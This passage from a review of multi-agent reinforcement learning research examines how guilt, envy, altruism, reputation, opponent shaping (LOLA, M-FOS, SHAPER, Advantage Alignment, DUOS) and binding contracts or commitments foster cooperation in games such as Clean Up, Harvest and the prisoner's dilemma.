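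Guilt worked best in Clean Up. When all five agents had it, two of them cleaned consistently and the group's total reward rose. Guilt penalizes an agent for eating more than the others, and the agent can reduce that penalty by cleaning, which lets the others eat. Envy did not help in this game, because fining a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough. Envy overcomes second-order free-riding by giving the punisher a private reason to punish. With α = 5, one of the best settings, an agent that is 10 apples behind one rival loses 12.5 on every step until the gap changes. Fining the rival reduces the agent's own reward by only 1 and puts the rival behind, so it is worthwhile even if no agent changes its behaviour. The apples survived, but the group lost a huge amount of reward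 to fines.

The benefits of these penalties disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. A prompt penalty lowers an agent's reward right after it overharvests, whereas the loss of future apples lowers its reward much later.

Agents with guilt are also easy to exploit. In Clean Up, a selfish agent can let them do the cleaning, so guilt sustained cooperation only when a large share of the group had it.

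### Altruism and influence

An altruistic agent adds a fraction w of every other player's reward to its own. In the four-player public goods game, contributing 10 costs the contributor 6 and gives each of the other three players 4. An altruist therefore contributes if 12w is at least 6, or w is at least 0.5. For n players, the required w is (10 − 16/n)/(16 − 16/n), which never exceeds 0.625 and is the same as the discount factor needed for permanent punishment to work. Unlike punishment, altruism does not require anyone to notice a free-rider or coordinate a response.

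Willis and colleagues measured how much altruism agents need in practice. They made selfishly trained agents share a growing part of their rewards, so each agent gained when the others did. In one of the seven-player games, total reward averaged 295 when agents valued another player's reward at a third of their own, and 540 when they valued it at two fifths. Sharing more brought no further improvement.

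Wei and colleagues combined altruism with a preference for equal rewards. In Clean Up and Harvest, their agents earned more in total than ordinary or inequity-averse agents, and their rewards were more equal. Altruism mainly encouraged agents to contribute, while the preference for equality made the contributions mutual.

Agents can also learn to cooperate without taking anyone else's reward into account. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues review several such methods for Clean Up in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). In one, by Jaques and colleagues, an agent earns a bonus when its actions strongly affect what others do next. A later section covers contracts, which researchers have also tested in Clean Up.

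Most forms of altruism and inequity aversion assume that agents can see each other's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent instead learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same model to estimate how well others are doing from what it sees happen to them. The estimates are most accurate when all agents get the same reward for the same event, as they did in the main experiments.

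In all three games tested, the best agents of this kind earned more in total than ordinary PPO agents. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates outperformed those that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues report that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing.

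### Reputation among people and agents

In a 2025 experiment, Hughes and colleagues tested whether agents in Clean Up behave like people by having 120 people play in groups of five. In half the episodes, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each person had recently cleaned. In the other half, the players were anonymous. People cleaned more and earned more when others could identify them.

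The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. The agents had a motive to collect apples and a reputation motive, which penalized them for cleaning less than the group average and, much less heavily, for cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, noise corrupted the information about who had cleaned. Like the people, the agents cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable.

That similarity is partly built in, since the agents' motive depends on information that anonymity removes. Identifiable people and identifiable agents also both took turns cleaning, and groups that took turns more earned more. This second similarity is more informative because, although the penalties push agents towards equal contributions, the agents could also have achieved this by dividing the river into territories.

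Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than keeping to separate territories. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer, which gives the others a clear cue to take over. Five agents exploring at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate territories long enough to learn that this works.

The agents did not need fixed partners, either. Each training episode drew five of the 120 agents at random, and the final tests also used random groups. However, all the agents had learned in the same population and with the same motive.

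In Clean Up, agents were intrinsically motivated to have a good reputation, but reputation can also affect payoffs directly. *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (Xie and Szolnoki, 2025) studies a public goods game in which a good reputation raises a player's income, and the size of contributions depends partly on the reputation of the group's organiser. Cooperation rose, although some agents kept switching between contributing and defecting.

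### Are these agents still self-interested?

Cooperation may be unsurprising when researchers reward agents for being fair, generous or well regarded. This matters little if the agents are meant to model people, who often care about fairness, but it matters more if they represent firms or other parties that care only about their own returns.

Hughes and colleagues reply that their agents do not rely on the reputation motive for reward. The motive can only subtract from an agent's reward, so apples are the only source of positive reward. By the end of training, the reputation penalties are also small compared with the income from apples. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the motive mainly encourages agents to explore cleaning, which selfish learners would rarely discover.

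But the motive may still matter when penalties are small, just as a fine can deter people who never have to pay it. A stronger test would be to remove the motive after training and let the agents continue learning. If they kept cleaning, their cooperation would no longer depend on the motive.

Even then, someone would have to choose to give agents these motives, and a selfish agent can exploit one motivated by guilt. Hughes and colleagues cite simulations by Wang and colleagues in which altruistic motives evolved alongside learning. These motives did not emerge when an agent's evolutionary success depended only on its own rewards, but they could when the success of group members was linked.

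## Learners that take account of how others learn

Most of the remedies in the previous section changed what agents want. Opponent shaping leaves each agent selfish and changes what it assumes about the others. Where an independent learner treats its partners as fixed, a shaping agent assumes that they will update on whatever it does now, and it chooses its behaviour partly for the effect on those updates. (Researchers in this field use "opponent" for any other agent, including one worth cooperating with.)

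### LOLA and the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this assumption into the policy gradient and called the result LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted rewards. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which this literature calls naive, moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the partner has taken one naive learning step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. Here η is the partner's assumed learning rate. For small steps,

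V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The partner's step depends on θ₁, because what the partner gains by changing depends on how the agent responds. Foerster and colleagues differentiate with respect to θ₁, holding ∂V₁/∂θ₂ fixed, and get the direction of the LOLA update:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary policy gradient. In the part after it, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent would benefit if the partner changed, and the second derivative measures how strongly the agent can alter the partner's incentive to change. (With many parameters, these become vectors and a matrix.)

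A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why the added term favours tit-for-tat. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, which matches Foerster and colleagues' payoffs apart from a constant. The partner cooperates in a share y of rounds. The agent cooperates with probability r after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects, so r = 1 amounts to tit-for-tat and r = 0 to constant defection. Compared with mutual defection, the agent gains (2 − r)y per round on average and the partner gains (2r − 1)y.

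The ordinary gradient for r is −y, because returning a favour lowers the learner's payoff, so r falls. Once r is below 0.5, the partner does better by cooperating less, and both end up defecting. LOLA adds η × (2 − r) × 2 to this gradient. At r = 0.4 and y = 0.5, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the added term is 3.2η, so r rises if η is above about 0.16. Once r passes 0.5, the partner gains by cooperating more.

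In the experiments, each agent remembered only the previous round, and the discount factor γ was 0.96. Each agent received −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

Foerster and colleagues also report a tit-for-tat probability of 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners, using exact gradients. The figure for naive learners can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because if a fifth of the pairs had earned −1, the average reward would have been about −1.8 or better. The rewards are therefore the safer measure.

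Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A second-order version, which anticipates a LOLA partner, earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA itself did. So when both agents use LOLA, neither gains by switching to either of the other two rules, which is the property Brafman and Tennenholtz require of a learning equilibrium.

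LOLA has three main costs:

- **It needs the partner's parameters.** An agent can instead fit a model to the partner's actions, but the results get worse. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents on a small grid collect red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% with a fitted model.
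- **It needs second derivatives.** Estimates of these from sampled games are noisy, and anticipating many learning steps is impractical.
- **It assumes a naive partner.** This is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise traces LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead in the expectation that the other will comply.

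The last problem can be disastrous in the game of Chicken, where two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight earns 1 if the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash and each loses 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

### Learning over whole training histories

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, avoids differentiating through the partner's learning by treating that learning as part of a longer game. On each move of the longer game, the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode of the original game, and the partner then updates its policy. The agent's score is its total reward over, for example, 100 such episodes, so a standard method such as PPO or a genetic algorithm can train it. An M-FOS agent can accept losses early in the partner's training to earn more later.

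The table gives Lu and colleagues' results for the same prisoner's dilemma.

| Learner A | Learner B | A's reward | B's reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 | −2.18 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

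A naive learner that plays against M-FOS does worse than if it had always defected, which would guarantee it at least −2. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates. It then alternates between defection and a milder form of exploitation, and the naive learner's gradient steps are too slow for it to adapt in time. Total welfare still rises because M-FOS gains more than the naive learner loses.

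The milder form resembles extortion, a strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. In the stripped-down game, if r is 0.6, the partner still gains by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate fully. It then earns 0.2 more than under mutual defection and the extorter earns 1.4 more, whereas each would earn 1 more if r were 1. Lu and colleagues confirmed that M-FOS finds such strategies. They paired it with a partner that always plays its best response to M-FOS's next policy, and M-FOS averaged −0.71.

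The result against LOLA undermines the claim that LOLA is safe to deploy, but that result depended on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. The table gives results for the genetic algorithm, the better of their two training methods. When they used PPO instead, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA earned −1.02, close to the scores for full cooperation.

M-FOS uses one policy to play the game and a second to steer the first. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) merged the two into a single recurrent network called SHAPER. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new partner arrives. In a finite prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER scored −0.1 a round and its naive partners scored −2.8, close to the −3 that a player gets for cooperating with a defector.

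Khan and colleagues also tested a grid world in which agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, and the mix they hold sets their probability of cooperating. SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. Besides reciprocating, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins early in its partner's training, especially the defect coins, which left the partner with mostly cooperate coins to learn from.

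They found flaws in the Coin Game too. A competent agent can reach every coin first, which stops a beginner from learning. An agent without memory can also appear to retaliate, because the current positions often show who has just defected. Good scores in the Coin Game are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to reward and punish.

### Why two shapers sometimes cooperate

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) investigated why two shapers would cooperate if shapers learn to extort, using exact gradients in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the agents started from constant defection. When the researchers paired two of these extorters, both became cooperative. In the stripped-down game, an extorter with r = 0.6 makes cooperation worthwhile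 for any agent it meets, including another extorter.

Shapers that trained only with each other from the start never escaped mutual defection. Without naive learners to observe, they could not discover that their behaviour changes what a partner does later. In a mixed group, training with naive learners pushed the shapers away from defection, and training with other shapers pushed them away from extortion. Cooperation emerged in these groups across 32 random seeds. Lu and colleagues had used the same two kinds of partner in sequence, pairing M-FOS with naive learners at first and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

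This account also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, so the agent is in effect responding to another shaper as well as shaping a learner. When agents looked many steps ahead, the simulated learner behaved less like the partner, and Meulemans and colleagues found that both agents then tried to extort each other and earned little.

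COALA-PG corrects an error in how earlier methods assign credit. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so one action in one game has only a small effect on the update, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in every game of the batch. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with later rewards across the whole batch, whereas M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode.

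In a finite prisoner's dilemma run with five seeds, COALA-PG agents exploited naive learners and cooperated with each other. They had to infer from play which type they faced. Agents that used the same network but trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. In a two-player version of Clean Up, COALA-PG agents earned more than the alternatives, shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less. However, they cooperated with each other in this game only after training in a mixed group, and they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning.

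### Shaping through the partner's values

An approach that needs less computation is to influence the partner's estimates of what each action is worth, without modelling the partner's learning steps. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the partner chooses action b in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂ is the partner's estimate of that action's long-run value. If the agent defects more often after the partner defects, the partner's estimated value for defecting falls, so the partner defects less. The agent can estimate this effect from ordinary game records, without second derivatives.

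LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other in the Coin Game, where unconditional cooperators get 0.35, and lost only 0.05 per step against a constant defector. On larger grids, where retaliation takes more moves, all three LOQA runs passed a strict test of cooperation and resistance to exploitation up to a 6 × 6 grid, and two of three passed at 7 × 7. M-FOS and an improved version of LOLA failed on every grid larger than 3 × 3. LOQA handles only a finite list of actions, and it cannot shape a partner whose behaviour does not follow its own value estimates.

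Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to one extra term in the policy gradient. An action's advantage, A, is the difference between its long-run value and the average value of the agent's position. A policy gradient makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Duque and colleagues replace agent 1's advantage at step t with

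A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k < t, the superscripts 1 and 2 denote the agent and its partner, and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum records how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. If it is positive, actions that help the partner become more likely. If it is negative, they become less likely.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and the agent cooperates at step 2, with an advantage of −1 for itself (A¹₂) and 2 for its partner (A²₂). An ordinary policy gradient would make this action less likely regardless of what happened earlier. Under Advantage Alignment, whether the action becomes more or less likely depends on steps 0 and 1.

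| A¹₀ and A¹₁ | Discounted sum | Extra term | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71 | +3.08 | +2.08 |
| −1 and −1 | −0.81 − 0.9 = −1.71 | −3.08 | −4.08 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.16 | −1.16 |

After two gains, the agent becomes more likely to cooperate, even though cooperating costs it 1. After two losses, the extra term changes sign and makes cooperation even less attractive than usual. A loss that follows an equal gain slightly outweighs it, because it is more recent. (In their own experiments, Duque and colleagues weighted all earlier steps equally, which worked better.)

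"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" proves that LOQA's update has the same form as Advantage Alignment's, apart from a scaling factor. Under an assumption about how the parameters represent the policy, it proves that LOLA's update also multiplies the two agents' advantages. It further proves that the term Advantage Alignment adds vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, because every action that a player uses there has an advantage of zero. This keeps good equilibria stable, but it also means that the term does not move agents away from constant defection if they are already exactly there.

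In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned, on average over ten seeds, a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In a bargaining game, they cooperated with each other, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them. PPO agents that trained on the sum of both players' rewards also cooperated with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them.

### More than two players

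With more players, each shaper has less influence on what any one partner learns. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) tested LOLA and SHAPER in four games with three to five players, using five seeds. A single SHAPER among naive learners usually raised welfare more than a single LOLA agent, and it exploited the others in all the three-player games. The benefits of shaping over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew.

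Games that reward cooperation only when enough players take part were especially hard. In one, players received a shared benefit only if at least three cooperated, whether the group had four players or five. If everyone chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger group is more likely to discover the benefit. The difficulty of a game therefore doesn't depend only on the number of players.

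Adding more SHAPERs did not reliably help either. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. When they were the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that welfare fell. In a game where one player can clear a snowdrift for everyone, more SHAPERs raised welfare, because they only had to get one naive learner to do the work. In the two games that required broad cooperation, two SHAPERs coordinated in groups of three, but SHAPERs failed in larger groups. The SHAPERs in each group had evolved together, so the successes don't show that they could coordinate with unfamiliar shapers.

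Advantage Alignment extends to larger groups by summing the extra term over all the other agents, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does in a climate-investment simulation covered in a later section. Duque and colleagues tried the method in a seven-player version of Harvest, with five copies of their agent and two agents that overharvest. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no alternative scored above 0.94. They selected the best of ten seeds for this test, so the result doesn't show how often the method does this well.

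### Update rules found by search

People designed all the update rules above. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network, called DUOS, to act as the update rule. After each match, DUOS uses the agent's own record of play and its own payoffs to decide how much to change its probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained DUOS to maximise reward over 100 matches. At first, 40% of its partners were copies of DUOS, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They then added partners trained specifically to exploit it.

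In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in about half of the rounds at first and in 92.9% by the end, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When DUOS used its final strategy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the gradual change in DUOS's behaviour had produced the cooperation. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end. Pairs from different training runs behaved similarly, a test few shaping methods have passed.

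DUOS did not repeat this success in the Coin Game. The rule it learned there was practically identical to an ordinary policy gradient, and DUOS came third of five methods in the tournament. Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the rule was too restrictive, since it could only rescale an ordinary update.

Lee and colleagues' tournament also tested earlier methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners got almost the lowest reward of any method when they played copies of themselves, but those trained with Lu and colleagues' gradual switch to self-play cooperated almost fully. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' finding that the mix of training partners matters as much as the algorithm. Lee and colleagues excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment because neither passed their reproduction checks, so the strong published results for both need further confirmation.

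### Is this still independent learning?

Shaping methods depart from independent learning to different degrees, depending on what they need to know about the partner.

| Method | What it uses about the partner |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters (or a model fitted to its actions), rewards and learning rule |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Rewards, to estimate the partner's values |
| M-FOS | Policy in simple matrix games; rewards in the Coin Game |
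| SHAPER, COALA-PG | Observed behaviour over many episodes |
| DUOS, after training | Observed behaviour in each match |

Access to the partner's rewards is a mild assumption in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can work them out from its own payoffs by swapping the roles, but a much stronger one between firms that keep their costs secret.

SHAPER and COALA-PG come closest to independent learning, along with in-context co-player inference, which Lee and colleagues place in the same family. Like independent learners, these agents learn from their own histories and treat a learning partner as part of the environment, but they do so over a longer period. Their training requires partners that repeatedly start learning from scratch. Lee and colleagues used about 2.8 million training histories for the self-play version of M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma. Such training is possible in a simulator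 but not in a real market, where a firm cannot restart its rivals.

Researchers also have to arrange the training so that shapers cooperate with each other. For M-FOS and COALA-PG, they chose when the agents met naive learners and when they met other shapers. For DUOS, Lee and colleagues also changed the reward. When two copies trained together, each received the average of their rewards. This removed any gain from exploiting a copy, so the cooperation between copies did not come from self-interest alone.

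## Binding contracts, commitments and payments between agents

Researchers can change the rules of the game so that a selfish agent does best by cooperating, instead of changing how the agent learns (as opponent shaping does) or its objective (as guilt or altruism does). The new rules let agents bind themselves before they act, for example by promising payments or committing to a joint plan. Something outside the game then has to enforce the agreement.

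### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign contracts that move reward between them (*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*). In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 1.5 units of reward. With the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, the contract changes the rewards in two of the four outcomes.

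| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 (without contract: −3, 0) |
| Row defects | −1.5, −1.5 (without contract: 0, −3) | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, if the partner cooperates, a player gets −1 for cooperating and −1.5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets −1.5 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Cooperation is better either way, even in a single round, so the players need no memory, patience or threats. Both would sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get −2, while with it they both cooperate, get −1 and never have to pay.

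The payment needed to deter defection depends on the game's payoffs. With these payoffs, any payment above 1 is enough. In the textbook game, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so a defector who paid 1.5 would still end up with 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating.

### Why every equilibrium becomes optimal

In the general version, one agent proposes a contract before play begins. The contract sets out who pays whom for every situation and combination of actions, and the payments always sum to zero. If all the other agents accept, the payments apply for the rest of the game. Otherwise, all the agents play the original game.

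Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this extended game maximises welfare. The folk theorem promises much less, since it only adds good equilibria to the bad ones. The argument works backwards from the end of the game:

1. Take the joint plan with the highest possible welfare, W. A contract can make anyone who departs from the plan pay the others more than the departure could ever gain, so under that contract every agent follows the plan.
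2. If agent j rejects, it gets vⱼ, its payoff in the equilibrium of the original game. It therefore accepts any contract that gives it more than vⱼ and rejects any that gives it less.
3. By adding fixed payments to the contract, the proposer can leave each of the others just above vⱼ and keep practically everything else, which comes to W − Σvⱼ.
4. Suppose some equilibrium had a lower welfare, W′. The others would still get at least vⱼ each, so the proposer would get at most W′ − Σvⱼ. It would gain by proposing the contract from step 3 instead, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

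In step 2, play after a rejection must be the same whichever contract the agents turned down. If several agents must accept, each must also vote as though its own vote decided the outcome. Otherwise, they could all reject the contract because each expects another to do so.

The theorem also depends on four larger assumptions. All agents observe the full state of the game. The available contracts include the penalties in step 1 and the fixed payments in step 3. Enforcement is perfect, even for penalties far larger than anything an agent could earn, though a real firm might escape such a penalty through bankruptcy. Finally, only one agent makes proposals.

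The proposer can take the whole gain from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, W is −2 and the partner gets −2 if it rejects, so the proposer can propose a contract in which both cooperate and the partner pays it 1. The proposer then gets 0 and the partner gets −2, the same as the partner would get under mutual defection. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, full contribution yields 64 in total. The proposer could keep 34 and leave the other three with the 10 each they would have had anyway. These outcomes count as optimal because welfare depends only on the total, regardless of how the players divide it.

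Letting a second agent make proposals does not always fix this. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two proposers can end up in an inefficient equilibrium. Step 4 works because a lone proposer collects every increase in welfare, but an agent that has to compete for the gain may prefer a large share of a smaller total.

### When each player makes its own promises

Economists had already found this problem in a setting where players can commit to payments without anyone else's consent. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let all players announce binding payments at the same time, each depending on what everyone then does. They showed that the players often fail to reach an efficient outcome. This contradicts a widespread view among economists, going back to Ronald Coase, that such players should reach one if bargaining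 costs nothing.

In one of their examples, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. If both contribute, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each offers to pay the other 2 for contributing, it is an equilibrium for both to contribute, which is Coase's solution.

But the row player can do better by promising to pay the column player slightly more than 1 for each contribution either player makes. This is just enough to make the column player contribute even when the row player does not. It also makes contributing more expensive for the row player, who therefore won't contribute. The row player ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, and total welfare falls from 4 to 3. The column player can gain in the same way, so the efficient pair of offers is not an equilibrium.

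In Jackson and Wilkie's test for two players, an outcome can survive only if it gives each player at least its "solo payoff", the amount that player could secure if it alone could promise payments. Here each solo payoff is 3, and no outcome gives the players 6 in total. The textbook prisoner's dilemma also fails the test. A player could defect and pay its partner just over 1 to cooperate, which would secure it almost 4. The two solo payoffs therefore add up to almost 8, but mutual cooperation yields only 6 in total.

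With the LOLA payoffs, the same manoeuvre guarantees a player −1, which is also the payoff from mutual cooperation, and cooperation passes the full version of the test too. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CoopEval* that Jackson and Wilkie showed one-sided promises fail in the prisoner's dilemma. This is true only for some payoffs, and Jackson and Wilkie give a prisoner's dilemma in which both players cooperate.

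Efficient outcomes are easier to support with three or more players. A player can rule out one of its own actions by promising to pay a large sum M to each of the others if it takes that action. With two players, the other can cancel this by promising M back, but with three, a player who tried to do so would have to return 2M after receiving only M. Any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game then becomes an equilibrium. But all the original equilibria remain, including the one where nobody contributes, so this result resembles the folk theorem more than the contract theorem.

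Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, looked for a procedure that prevents the manipulation. They consider the simplest remedy, letting any player cancel all the promises after seeing them, unrealistic when contracts are binding. In their alternative, players promise small, capped amounts over many rounds, and the process continues only while everyone agrees.

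Geffner and colleagues illustrate gradual promises of payment with a game whose only equilibrium gives both players 0, while another outcome gives the first player 10 and the second −3. With a cap of 1 per round, the first player adds 1 to its promise in each of six rounds, which turns the payoffs into 4 and 3. If either player departs from the schedule, both stop and play the original equilibrium. The cap keeps each round of promises too small to destroy that equilibrium, so the threat to return to it stays credible. Apart from some degenerate cases, this method can reach any division of the maximum welfare that makes every player better off than in an equilibrium of the original game.

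### From equilibria to what agents learn

Like the folk theorem, these results describe equilibria, which learners may never reach. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find the procedure too intricate to discover, disagree about how to divide the gain, or settle in a new inefficient equilibrium. They expect these problems to be limited in practice but don't prove that agents converge.

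Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts on learning agents in five games with two, four and eight agents, running each five times. Ordinary PPO with contracts fell short in the four-agent and eight-agent versions of the river-cleaning game Clean Up.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why agents may struggle to recognise a good contract. Two untrained agents that choose at random each average −1.5 without the contract, the mean of −1, −3, 0 and −2. They average the same with it, because the payments only move reward from one agent to the other. The contract becomes valuable once the agents have learned to cooperate under it and to defect without it. Until then, they have no reason to sign, and agents that seldom sign get little practice at playing under a contract.

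Larger groups make this worse. If each agent other than the proposer accepts at random half the time, a group of two signs half of the contracts proposed, a group of four signs 1 in 8, and a group of eight signs 1 in 128.

Christoffersen and colleagues' remedy, MOCA, trains the two skills separately. It first imposes randomly chosen contracts so that the agents learn how to play under each one. It then holds that behaviour fixed while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. This recovered the lost welfare in the larger Clean Up games. Like the training of shapers, however, MOCA needs an experimenter in charge, and its first phase forces contracts on the agents, whereas the theorem assumes that contracts are voluntary.

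The experiments also used a much narrower set of contracts than the theorem requires. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that agents in this line of research bargain only over a parameter of a fixed contract. For instance, the researcher decides that the contract will reward cleaning, and the agents negotiate the size of the reward. A broader set would be closer to what the theorem requires, but the agents would have to search through many more useless contracts.

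### Committing to actions

Agents can also commit to actions without changing their rewards, which helps when they have no way to transfer reward. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, call their version a Markov Commitment Game. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they carry out their proposals; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

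A player can therefore offer to cooperate without risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, it proposes cooperation, commits to it only if its partner has proposed the same, and otherwise defects. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, and that it is better for both players than any other equilibrium.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If one player always proposes to defect, the other can do no better than to defect. Under the contract theorem, a single proposer can move the group out of a bad equilibrium by making an offer that the others gain from accepting. Here each agent proposes only its own action, so none can do this alone.

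Zhu and colleagues designed a policy-gradient method, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), to find the good equilibrium. A DCL agent accounts for how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, so it needs the other agents' policies, or estimates of them. An optional addition penalises an agent during training if the joint proposal would leave any player worse off than free choice would. The agents can still refuse any proposal, but with this penalty they no longer learn from their own rewards alone.

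Zhu and colleagues averaged their results over ten seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the table above, DCL agents learned to cooperate. Agents that had to estimate each other's policies also learned to cooperate, after larger swings during training. When the agents had not all committed, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so their cooperation depended entirely on the commitment device. They also accepted a plan in which they defected while their partner cooperated, but rejected the reverse.

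In a harder game, no plan for a single round benefits both players. If one takes the first action and the other takes the second, they get −1 and 2. If they choose the same action, both get 0. DCL agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 and groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10, using five seeds. With the added penalty, agents agreed on a joint proposal more than 99% of the time at every group size, and most of them learned to contribute. This is an unusually good result for a group of ten. An agent cannot free-ride on the others' commitments, because the others are bound only if it is bound too. The same rule gives every agent a veto, so one faulty or stubborn agent could stop the whole group from cooperating.

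Zhu and colleagues ran MOCA's published code and found that its contracting agents ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, just like independent PPO agents. They attributed this to the lack of a hand-picked set of contracts and hand-written rules. Because they were proposing a rival method, they may have tuned MOCA less carefully than their own, but the failure is consistent with the difficulty of searching a large set of contracts. Agents may fail to find a contract that makes cooperation the dominant choice, even when one exists.

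### Handing the decision to a mediator

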